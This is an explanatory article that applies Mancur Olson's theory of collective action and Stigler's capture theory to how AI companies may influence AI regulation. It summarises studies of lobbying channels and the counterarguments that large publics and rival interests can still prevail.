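# Olson's logic of collective action and the influence of AI companies on AI policy

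## Olson's argument: why small groups organize and large ones often do not

The logic of collective action is a theory about why some groups of people or firms organize to pursue a shared interest while others, sometimes with more at stake in total, do not. The American economist Mancur Olson set it out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Its best-known conclusion is that small groups whose members each have much to gain or lose organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Writers on politics often restate this as a contest between a concentrated interest, where a few people or firms each have a large stake in a policy, and a diffuse interest, where many people each have a small one. Many writers on AI policy apply the argument to the companies that build advanced AI systems, and expect those companies to shape the rules meant to bind them.

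How much support the argument lends to that expectation depends on its steps, a few of which need some elementary calculus.

### The view that Olson attacked

When Olson wrote, most social scientists assumed that people with a common interest will act on it. They expected workers who would gain from higher wages to form a union, and consumers who would lose from a tariff to lobby against it. Marx's theory of class action relied on this assumption, as did the "group theory" then dominant in American political science, which held that policy results from pressure between groups. David Truman, a group theorist, was fairly relaxed about lobbies because he thought that if manufacturers asked for too much, the consumers they threatened would organize, and that fear of this would restrain the manufacturers in advance.

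A shared interest in a policy does not guarantee that a group will organize to lobby for it. Suppose that Congress grants an industry a tariff. Every domestic producer benefits from the higher price, including those that gave the lobby nothing. A lobbying victory is therefore a collective good, a benefit that, once provided, nobody can feasibly withhold from any member of the group, whether or not that member helped to pay for it. It is a good only for the group in question, and the tariff's repeal would be a collective good for the industry's customers. Each producer wants the tariff but would like the others to pay for the campaign. Economists call this free riding, enjoying a collective good while leaving its cost to others.

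Olson compares the lobby with a competitive market. Wheat farmers all want a higher price for wheat and could get one if they all grew less, but each still grows as much as is profitable because one farm's harvest is too small to move the price. Economists readily accept this about markets, and Olson argues that they should not expect the same farmers to give money voluntarily to a lobby that seeks the higher price from the government. He also doubts that loyalty or ideology will usually persuade people to contribute. The national state can draw on patriotism and provides order its citizens could hardly live without, yet it levies taxes, and no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

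Olson argues that one member's decision to stop paying leads others to stop only if they notice it. In a very large organization, one missing subscription does not perceptibly change anyone else's burden, so nobody has a reason to react to it. This is his answer to the objection that a sensible member will keep paying because, if he stops, others will stop too and the whole campaign will fail. Much of the theory depends on whether members notice when someone stops contributing.

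### The model

Let T be the amount of the collective good that a group obtains: the size of a tax rebate, for instance, or the degree to which a regulator relaxes a rule. Its cost, C, rises with T. Olson also assumes a substantial fixed cost, since a group must often set up an organization before it obtains anything. Write V_g for the value of the good to the whole group and V_i for its value to one member, i. That member's share of the benefit is then F_i = V_i/V_g, and a member who pays the entire bill has a net gain of

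A_i = V_i − C = F_i V_g − C.

How much would such a member buy? He goes on until one more unit would cost him as much as it brings him. If his share is constant, setting the derivative of A_i to zero gives his stopping point:

F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT.

The group as a whole does best by going on until one more unit costs as much as it brings to everybody:

dV_g/dT = dC/dT.

The two conditions differ only by the factor F_i. A member acting alone bears the full cost of each extra unit but receives only the fraction F_i of its value, so he provides less than the amount that is best for the group.

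Because of the fixed cost, it is a separate matter whether he buys any at all. Paying alone makes sense only if V_i exceeds C. Dividing both sides by V_g turns this into

F_i > C/V_g.

In words, the member's share of the benefit must be larger than the cost divided by the group's benefit. If some member meets this condition at the amount of the good where he would stop buying more, Olson claims "a presumption" that the group will get its collective good. He claims only a presumption because several members who each meet the condition might all wait for one another to pay, though he doubts they would keep making that mistake forever.

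### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Suppose that one side gains $1 billion if a proposed rule passes, the other gains $1 billion if it fails, and an effective campaign costs either side $50 million. The cost is 5% of the benefit, so a member will pay for a campaign alone only if it would receive more than 5% of its side's gain. The table shows three groups that might make up a side.

| Members | Gain to each | Share of the benefit | Cost to each if all pay equally |
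|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal firms | $200 million | 20% | $10 million |
| 40 equal firms | $25 million | 2.5% | $1.25 million |
| 100 million users | $10 | 0.000001% | 50 cents |

The five firms are what Olson calls a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for it alone. Any of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $150 million ahead, so it may well go forward even if the firms do not organize.

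None of the forty firms would spend $50 million alone to gain $25 million, but three of them could profit by paying about $17 million each. If all forty were paying and one dropped out, each of the others would owe roughly $32,000 more. Their finance departments would notice, and the firm thinking of dropping out knows this. The forty firms are an intermediate group, in which no member would pay alone but the others notice whether each member contributes. Olson regards the outcome for such a group as indeterminate. The firms may or may not reach an agreement, and without some coordination they will get nothing.

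The users have the same $1 billion at stake as each of the other two groups. Each user would receive $10 for contributing 50 cents, yet the campaign does not happen. If one user keeps her 50 cents, the cost to each of the others rises by about five billionths of a dollar, and her choice has almost no effect on whether she gets her $10. This is a latent group, one so large that nobody notices a single contribution, and it does not organize without some further inducement.

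In Olson's theory, the distribution of stakes and the cost of acting matter as well as the size of the group. If one of the forty firms had a tenth of the industry's stake, it would gain $100 million and pay for the campaign by itself, making the group privileged. If the firms were equal but the campaign cost only $20 million, every one of them would be willing to pay for it alone. Olson notes that a group with very unequal members is more likely to get its collective good than an equal group of the same size. But he holds that larger groups generally do worse. As a group grows, each member's reward shrinks, it becomes harder to find a few members who gain enough to pay for everyone, and the costs of communicating and bargaining rise. He concludes that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests," though economists and sociologists still dispute the effect of size.

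One might suppose that firms in the same industry are too busy fighting each other to cooperate in politics. Olson has an answer to this. In the market a firm wants as few rivals as possible, because what one sells another cannot, and a price-fixing ring usually needs every firm in the industry, since a single outsider can undersell the rest. Lower taxes or a looser rule are different. One firm's enjoyment of them takes little or nothing from the others, so a lobby welcomes all comers and can survive a few free riders. The same companies may therefore be bitter rivals for customers and easy allies against a regulator. (A favour that benefits one company alone, such as an exemption written for it, is no collective good at all, and the company can be expected to pursue it like any other purchase.)

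### Why small groups still do too little, and who pays

Even a privileged group gets less of the good than it would like. In another invented case, T units are worth 100T to the group and cost T squared. One more unit is always worth 100 to the group and costs about 2T, so the group does best at T = 50. One member gets 40% of the benefit and six others get 10% each. The large member gains 40 from each unit, so it stops at 20 units, where 2T = 40. A small member acting alone would stop at 5 units, where 2T = 10. But it already gets the large member's 20 units free, and another would cost it about 40 and bring it only 10, so it buys none.

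So the group ends up with 20 units when 50 would serve it best, and one member with 40% of the benefit has paid the entire cost. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small; the quotation marks are his. The word is not a moral judgment here, and the large member still gains, since it spends 400 and receives 800. A fixed cost would increase the contrast between members. A small member buying its 5 units would net only 25, so a fixed cost of 30 would deter it from buying any, while the large member would still net 370.

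All seven members would be better off if each paid the same share of the cost as it received of the benefit. They would then all want 50 units, and the net gain would rise from 400 to 1,000 for the large member and from 200 to 250 for each small member. Sharing the cost this way is Olson's condition for a voluntary group to reach its optimum. The members of a small group therefore have something to bargain about, but they may not reach an agreement, because bargaining takes time and holding out for better terms is tempting.

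In real business associations, a few members often pay much of the cost. Olson cites a finding by the political scientist V. O. Key that in almost half of American trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the cost. In the National Association of Manufacturers, about 5% of the members supplied half the money.

### Selective incentives and the by-product theory

American workers, farmers and doctors had large and powerful lobbies in 1965, even though latent groups would not be expected to organize. Olson explains these lobbies by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Examples include services that only members can buy and compulsion, as with taxes.

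An organization that only lobbies has no legal power to make people join, and what it wins goes to members and non-members alike. Olson therefore argues that the large economic lobbies are by-products of organizations that people join for some other reason, or because they must. These organizations spend part of the money they collect on politics.

Labor unions mostly relied on compulsion. The first ones were small and local, as the theory would suggest, and the national unions that followed survived largely because they could make membership a condition of employment. By the time of the book, roughly 95% of unionized American workers were covered by arrangements that made it very hard to avoid joining or paying dues. The Wagner Act of 1935 obliged employers to bargain with any union that won a majority vote and expressly allowed the closed shop, in which an employer hires only union members.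 In 1937 alone, union membership rose by 55%. Olson concedes that the strikes over union recognition in those years may have partly resulted from growing membership rather than caused it. A few unions attracted members with rewards instead. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, offered sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits.

The farm organizations supply better evidence, because the incentives to join them changed while their lobbying continued. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew out of a government programme that paid for "county agents" to teach farmers improved methods. Many states would fund an agent only where farmers had formed an association, and members had priority for the agent's time. By 1921 the Federation had 466,000 members. Then a new agreement limited what agents could do for it, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though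 the Federation had helped to pass laws that farmers liked. Membership recovered as the agents began to administer New Deal farm aid, and grew further as state bureaus copied a scheme from Illinois, in which cooperatives and insurance companies reserved many of their benefits for members. By 1947 it had reached 1,275,000. Olson argues that membership did not follow the Federation's political record, as it should have if farmers had been joining for the sake of the lobbying.

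Doctors had reasons to join the American Medical Association and its local societies, which offered help in malpractice suits and a journal that 89% of doctors in one Michigan survey received. The law in many states required lawyers to belong to the state bar association. University professors, by contrast, got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, so the American Association of University Professors had little to offer them for joining, and it never gained anything like the doctors' political power.

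Olson chose these cases himself, and he may have passed over large lobbies that had no selective incentives. To his credit, he named a possible counterexample, the National Farmers Organization, which recruited members without offering business services and tried to raise prices by persuading farmers to hold back their produce. Its attempts had failed when he wrote, but he said that success without violence or other selective incentives would tend to refute his theory. He also conceded that the theory explains little about religious and philanthropic lobbies, or about people who work for lost causes. If the theory counted a charity donor's feeling of moral worth as a selective incentive, no behaviour could contradict it.

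Olson's entry on collective action in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (second edition, 2008) argues that a group will eventually act collectively if it is small or has selective incentives. Olson is more optimistic about small groups here than in the book, because he expects their members, given time, to bargain until they reach the group's optimum. He is more pessimistic about who gets left out. The unemployed cannot make membership a condition of a job and have no workplace to picket, whereas physicians and lawyers have selective incentives readily available. Olson concludes that collective action on the whole, though not in every case, favours those who are already well placed. Consumers remain his standard example of a group with neither small numbers nor selective incentives, since no major country has most of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for them.

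### From organized industry to captured regulator

Olson's model predicts which groups will organize, but not which will win. It has no voters or legislators, and it includes opponents only as resistance that raises the cost of the collective good. Olson did believe that organization helps groups win. He writes that small groups can often defeat large ones, and that single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of people. But he also observed that business as a whole, which is itself a latent group, had failed to stop the growth of welfare legislation and progressive taxation. In a 1971 appendix, he accepted that politicians seeking votes may serve people who have no lobby, and called this perfectly compatible with his argument. The two are compatible only if his prediction about which groups organize is kept separate from his observation about which groups win.

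The economist George Stigler (1971) analyzed regulation in terms of supply and demand. Industries want the state's help, and the political process allows relatively small groups to obtain it. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on political economy, Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact producer groups solve their collective action problem better than consumers do. Producers can then lobby, finance campaigns and offer jobs to politicians who leave office, while consumers are unorganized and know little about the matter. Stigler therefore argued, in a sentence quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese's chapter on his article, that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

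This claim is much stronger than Olson's model alone can support. It also assumes that officials respond to what organized industries offer, and that nothing else they want, such as votes from angry consumers, outweighs it. A later, otherwise admiring ProMarket assessment lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites that sentence.

Stigler's thesis became known as capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence causes regulation to serve the industry at the public's expense. People tend to allege capture after a disaster. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss reproduce a passage in which a newspaper columnist alleged it of the American offshore drilling regulator after the Gulf oil spill of 2010. But a lax rule may have causes other than industry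 influence, including ignorance, haste or an honest belief that strict rules do harm. Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, quoted in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* in the New Rambler Review, requires that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and that it do so through the industry's own "intent and action".

Someone must still decide what the public interest is. One of the two scholars who proposed the definition acknowledges this difficulty in ProMarket and suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as the measure. This works fairly well when an agency departs from its instructions, but it helps little when the industry helped write the statute or prevented one from passing. Moss and Carpenter also conclude from more recent empirical work that capture varies in degree and form, so an industry may shift a rule somewhat in its favor without controlling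 the regulator.

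## The case that AI companies will dominate AI policy

Writers who expect AI companies to dominate AI policy seldom spell out their reasoning in full. It comes to something like this:

1. A few companies develop the most capable AI systems.
2. AI policy can cost or save each of them a great deal of money.
3. The harms of lax rules fall on the public at large, and most people expect to bear only a small part of them.
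4. Officials depend on the companies to explain what the technology can do and what might go wrong with it.
5. Therefore the companies will get roughly the rules they want.

If the first three premises are true, the developers are a privileged group, or at worst an intermediate one, while the public is a latent group. Olson's theory then predicts that the developers will organize and most of the public will not. The fourth premise, a later addition, helps explain why the companies would win as well as organize. Stigler based that step on what industries can offer politicians. Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion because they think officials can get good advice elsewhere or fear voters more than companies.

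The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) briefly makes most of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. He cites Olson for the claim that the diffuse interest of voters cannot compete with the narrow interest of a regulated industry, and adds that agencies that lack expertise must turn to that industry for guidance. He concludes that "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them.

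People who want strict rules also accept the fourth premise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for regulating the most advanced models, concedes that private companies often hold the expertise regulators need, and that rules based on their advice may favor industry. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that this can happen without corruption. An official who asks a company how its model works may get an honest answer and still adopt the company's view of which problems matter.

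### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) argues that by the time regulators know the right rule for AI, the companies may be strong enough to block it. With an established technology, he says, policymakers know which rule is best and can impose it before an industry becomes powerful, but they do not yet know the best rule for AI. They cannot keep AI in a laboratory until they have learned about all its harms, because many harms appear only when people use a technology. Regulators therefore learn while the industry grows and gains political power.

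Suppose regulators need five years of widespread use to learn which rule they want, and the industry needs three years to build a lobby that can stop a bill. Regulators will then know what to do two years after they have lost the power to do it. If the two numbers are swapped, they will know in time to act. Callander does not estimate either number, so his argument shows that the danger exists but not how likely it is.

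He also credits Olson with the lesson that people predicting political outcomes should look at the weight of the interest groups on each side and not too much at opinion polls. That goes further than Olson's model, which predicts who organizes.

In Callander's account, a group is powerful if it can deliver votes to politicians, directly or indirectly. He names four sources of this power:

- Numbers: how many voters work in the company, the industry or the businesses that supply and depend on it.
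- Message: how much sympathy the public has for the group.
- Money.
- Coverage: whether the group's voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count.

Commercial success does not automatically bring all four. A very valuable company with a small staff in one safe district, selling a product that people distrust, would have money and little else. But money alone may still bring considerable influence. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, because it used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle.

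The race also affects competition among the companies. The first firms in a market usually gain political influence first, and they can lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Newcomers who foresee this have a reason to copy that approach, so that nobody can turn the standards against them. The industry may then settle on whichever technology happened to come first and leave the alternatives unexplored. In other kinds of lock-in, a firm at least gets better at the method it sticks with, but Callander sees no such benefit when the cause is politics.

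Callander's first remedy is to weaken the link between market power and political power. Congress could delegate AI policy to an independent agency. The industry would find it harder to overrule the agency because changing its mandate might take a supermajority in the Senate. The industry might capture the agency instead, so Callander suggests creating a new one early. He asks how different finance would look if Congress had set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. A more modest option is to give one existing agency clear authority over AI, so that companies cannot choose the friendliest regulator.

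The second remedy is to shape the industry so that no company combines all the sources of power. Regulation could separate the businesses with the most money from those with many jobs and a message that the public likes. Callander hopes that the separate parts would then compete in politics and, as they lobbied, reveal what they know about the technology. He does not reconcile this hope with a result he reports from his work with another economist, that more competition in the market makes it harder for a policymaker to extract what firms know about harms. Either remedy would also need legislation that the industry had reason to oppose, so Congress would have to act while it was still ahead in the race.

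### How the companies exert influence

Callander's chapter is a short argument without data. The most useful early study of what companies do is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts came from American universities, research organizations, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staffers, and four worked in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

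| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding, computing power or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
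| Status | Trading on technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving politicians money or other benefits | 4 |

As examples of agenda-setting, the experts mentioned companies' warnings that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and the safety policies that companies publish for themselves, which can become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said companies like to move a debate into technical detail, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily.

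These counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how far any channel changed a rule. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random. They held the interviews before the industry formed its large super PACs, which may be one reason so few experts named donations. Most of the experts did not think the companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. The experts proposed 14 different goals for regulation, so they might well have disagreed about which policies would count as captured.

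Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. Drawing on earlier research and ten months of weekly meetings, they listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters, published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law, which includes ignoring existing rules on matters such as copyright and privacy. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

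The 249 instances are weak evidence of how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure this. They count a company that exaggerates its technology, or a government that repeats an industry's arguments, whether or not any rule changed as a result. Wei's team uses a definition of capture that requires industry influence to have caused a policy outcome against the public interest, and many of the 249 instances may have led to no such outcome. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from Birhane and colleagues' own collection and in 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

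Still, both studies find that companies exert much of their influence through information and argument. AI developers already employ the engineers and hold the test results that officials ask about, because they need both to build their products. This lowers the cost of a campaign and so makes Olson's condition for acting alone easier to meet. Some of the developers' political influence is therefore a by-product of their business, just as the farm lobby was a by-product of selling insurance and supplies to farmers. Members of the public don't gain comparable expertise by using a chatbot.

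### Safety rules as a barrier to rivals

Callander worries that regulators will be too weak to act. Dickinson starts from similar premises but concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI alone. He expects new statutes to protect the largest companies from competition, and he thinks each new statute lets the strongest interest group bargain over legal principles that were already settled. He would rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury, which courts already apply to everybody.

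The economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how strict rules might serve an industry. Baptists support a ban on alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers benefit because the ban closes the legal shops that compete with them. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the two groups need not cooperate or even approve of each other.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, but argues that the companies may support regulation to head off harsher rules and to get relief from competition. By its account, five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, about ten more are close behind, and the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen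 by roughly 80% since 2023. An established company under this pressure might welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs smaller rivals more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

R Street also applies Olson's terms within the industry, arguing that large companies have already paid the fixed cost of organizing politically, while the entrepreneurs who might one day compete with them are an unorganized "latent" group. This is a good point, since companies that don't exist yet cannot lobby. But R Street gives no example of an AI rule that large developers backed and that then shut out rivals, so its case rests on the large developers' incentives.

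Thomas Metcalf (2025) warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in the journal *AI & Society*, that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he describes as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He also examines the injustices that captured safety rules would probably create and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the dangers include barriers that protect dominant companies and harm smaller developers. Metcalf notes that researchers, politicians and the public support safety regulation. According to the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, that support makes capture easier because it gives self-interested rules a good reputation.

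*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the worry to other industries. A central AI regulator would give many groups a single place to lobby for protection. Licensed professionals, for instance, might ask for a rule that a member of their profession must review any AI output that competes with their work. Like R Street, the paper favors private governance. R Street's version relies on voluntary standards bodies, insurers, and competing firms that certify AI systems and would lose business if their assurances proved worthless.

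Companies can capture private regulators too. Experts in Wei's study doubted that AI auditors were independent enough, and noted that companies have more resources than other groups to take part in setting standards. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model, but competition pushes a certifier to be accurate only if the customers who pay it want accuracy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid these agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed.

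### Too little regulation or the wrong kind?

Both sides believe that large AI companies are well organized, that most of the people affected are not, and that officials rely too heavily on industry expertise. But one side expects the companies to ask for weak rules or none, while the other expects them to ask for rules that weigh more heavily on their competitors.

Some of the disagreement is about what "regulatory capture" means. According to Wei's team, most commentators on AI use the term for large firms' support for strict rules, such as licensing, that keep newcomers out. The team's own definition also covers lobbying that weakens rules in ways that harm the public interest. Someone who uses the narrower meaning will find no capture in a country that has no AI law, even if AI companies are the reason it has none.

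Most of the experts in Wei's study feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. Two of them doubted that it explained much at the time. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to worry about protecting them, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. According to *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the EU AI Act's "high risk" category, which carries stringent requirements. A company that wanted heavy rules as a barrier to entry would be unlikely to do that.

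Those who fear weak rules also dispute R Street's picture of the safety movement. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, says that the vast majority of efforts under the safety label have been voluntary and led by industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use supposedly protective technologies to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. If they are right, companies have mostly used safety advocates to avoid binding rules. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued during the British summit of 2023 that a safety rule is not evidence of capture merely because a large company can tolerate it.

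R Street could reply that a company may oppose most regulation and still shape whatever passes to hurt its rivals. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study described how a large company might do this by asking the government to write its existing practices into law. The law would then require nothing new of that company, while its competitors would have to pay to reach the same standard. Such a rule is too weak to make the leading company safer but still shuts out rivals.

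How much a rule shuts out rivals depends on whom it covers. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 1% of what a large company spends on a $1 billion training run, but half the budget of a start-up with $20 million. A law that applies only to very expensive models would spare the start-up, which answers much of R Street's objection. But it also gives the larger companies a reason to lobby over which models it covers. One of Wei's European interviewees reported that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU AI Act so that it would cover fewer models.

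Companies may also try to move a rule onto somebody else. Another European expert described attempts to shift requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses a game-theory model to show why this could matter. In the model, one company builds a general system, another adapts it for a particular use, and both can invest in safety. A badly designed minimum requirement on the second company can lead the first to invest less, because it free rides on the safety work the law requires of the second. Overall safety may then be lower than with no requirement. Better-designed requirements make the system safer and can leave both companies better off. A government could make this mistake without any lobbying, but a developer that wanted to shed its obligations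 would have a reason to encourage it.

Olson's argument suggests that weak rules are more likely than rules that shut out rivals. A looser rule is a collective good for the whole industry, so developers of every size can lobby for it together. A rule that shuts out rivals divides developers, and existing rivals have a concentrated interest in fighting it. Investors who hope to fund future rivals can fight it too. One expert in Wei's study noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation.

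The two sides also disagree about timing. Dickinson and Callander both think that legislators know too little about AI to write good detailed rules now. Callander fears that if they wait, the industry will become too strong for them to pass any, while Dickinson fears that if they act, they will be stuck with a bad law, because legislatures seldom repeal statutes and agencies are slow to revise their rules. The choice depends largely on whether it is harder to pass a law later or to fix a bad one. Callander's proposal to create an agency early is an attempt to avoid this choice, since Congress would settle who has authority over AI and leave the detailed rules until regulators know more. Dickinson would expect the companies to capture the agency in the meantime, and Callander admits that they might.

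## The case that large publics and rival interests can win

The prediction that AI companies will dominate AI policy depends largely on the claim that the public is too large to organize. Critics of Olson have disputed that claim since the early 1970s. Other critics accept it but deny that an unorganized public must lose. Still others point out that AI companies have organized opponents.

### Does size weaken a group?

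Olson held that larger groups generally do worse. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), reply that this is clearly true only when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. A university department with ten times the staff needs ten times as many shared computer terminals. But lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. Economists call this jointness of supply.

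Olson's own condition for a member to pay alone, F_i > C/V_g, leads to the same conclusion. If the group doubles in size and each newcomer gains as much as the existing members do, each member's share of the benefit, F_i, halves. C/V_g also halves, because the group's total benefit, V_g, doubles while the campaign's cost, C, stays the same. The condition is still that the member's own benefit exceeds the cost, V_i > C, whatever the group's size.

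However, a larger group is more likely to have a member who meets the condition. Suppose one person in a hundred cares enough, and has enough money, to pay for the good alone. The chance that a random group of n people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a group of 10, 63% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,000.

Larger groups may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users who want a $125 program and would give an average of $5 each. If every user would give $5, 25 must pay. If a few would give much more than the rest, the 15 most generous can cover the cost in a group of 100, and the 7 most generous can in a group of 10,000.

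If only one American in ten million were rich enough and worried enough about AI to pay for a national campaign, the country would have more than thirty such people. At the same rate, a trade with 100,000 members would almost certainly have none.

Oliver and Marwell concede to Olson that collective action almost never consists of tiny, unnoticed gifts from thousands of isolated people, and that a group whose members all have equally small stakes and resources will generally not act, whatever its size. In effect, they explain how a large group can act by pointing to a small group of large contributors within it. These contributors must be able to find one another, but wealthy people and political activists usually can.

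That small group may still fail to act. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña model a group of identical people who get a good only if enough of them contribute, and who otherwise lose their contributions. If the good takes more than one contributor and everyone follows the same strategy, the group's best chance of getting it falls as the group grows.

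A simpler game, in which one contributor is enough, shows why. Suppose the good is worth twice as much to each person as it costs one person to provide. If everyone independently contributes with the same probability, and nobody could gain by changing that probability, two people get the good 75% of the time and a hundred people only about 50% of the time, because each person in the larger group relies more on the others to contribute. Thirty rich donors who know one another can do better by talking, but Olson would call them an intermediate group and decline to predict the result.

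For AI policy, the number of sympathizers who do nothing matters less than whether the public includes a few rich or dedicated people who are in contact with each other, because a campaign by those few does not become more expensive when millions of others free-ride.

### Money and volunteers' time

Oliver and Marwell's argument works best for goods that people can share without using them up. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Esteban and Ray show that a larger group can have the advantage even when its members must divide the prize. In their model, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort of all the competing groups.

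The result depends on how quickly effort becomes more costly to the person making it. Let v(a) be the cost to one member of contributing an amount a. The elasticity of marginal cost is

α = a v″(a)/v′(a),

which is roughly the percentage increase in the cost of one more unit when the member's effort rises by 1%. If every unit costs the same, α is 0. If the total cost rises with the square of effort, α is 1. Esteban and Ray prove that when α is always above 1, larger groups are likelier to win however much of the prize their members must divide. When α is lower, larger groups still have the advantage if θ ≥ 1 − α, where θ is the fraction of each member's benefit that does not shrink as the group grows.

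Suppose that two groups compete and one has eight times as many members as the other. With α constant, the model gives the larger group these chances of winning:

| α | Members divide a fixed sum | Every member enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |

The larger group does better further down the table because it can spread the work. Eight hundred people can give an hour each more easily than a hundred people can give eight hours each.

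This is why it matters whether a campaign runs on money or on time. A company with large reserves can spend a second million dollars on advertising about as easily as the first, so its α is close to 0. A volunteer finds it much harder to give up a tenth evening in a month for meetings than the first. People who cannot borrow easily also find each further donation harder to afford. Esteban and Ray therefore expect large groups to form in fights over welfare or job training, and narrow ones in fights over tariffs and taxes on high earners. In AI policy, their argument suggests that companies have an advantage when the outcome depends on advertisements and lawyers, and that a large public does better when it depends on who turns up at a hearing or knocks on doors.

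Esteban and Ray assume that the first moments of effort are almost no burden, so everyone contributes a little. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, add a small fixed burden of taking part, such as the hour it takes to find out what a bill says. Large groups then fail to provide a good if each additional user takes enough away from the others. This would apply to a fixed fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but not to a safety rule that protects everybody equally. Even for the safety rule, though, most people with $10 at stake would not spend the hour.

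### Can the public win without organizing?

Olson accepted that politicians may serve people who never join any organization. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types, by whether their benefits fall on a few people or many and whether their costs do. AI policy has examples of all four.

| Type of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example from AI policy |
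|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | A tax break for data centres |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Compulsory safety tests for the leading developers |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Payments from developers to publishers for training data |
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Police work against AI fraud, paid for by taxpayers |

Olson's theory fits client politics very well but entrepreneurial politics less well, since the United States passed car safety and pollution laws over the objections of powerful industries. Wilson credited people such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who used scandals to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. Nader needed millions of drivers to care enough that a legislator could gain by helping them, but he did not need them to pay dues.

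Wilson's types depend on the costs and benefits people perceive, so a policy can move from one type to another as it gets more attention. Suppose Congress is considering a law to shield AI developers from lawsuits. While few people have heard of it, this is client politics. Then newspapers report that a chatbot encouraged a child to hurt himself. Parents now see the shield as a cost to them, and an ambitious senator can gain prominence by opposing it, as in entrepreneurial politics. If bereaved families and trial lawyers organize against it, both sides have a concentrated interest.

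A rule can also become majoritarian. Safety tests that delay new models burden everyone who uses AI at work as well as the developers, so once most voters use AI at work, most voters will have something to lose from the tests.

Olson's best reply is that organizations outlast public attention. Public anger may get the safety tests into law, but an agency must then spend years deciding what counts as a test, and the companies will have staff at every meeting.

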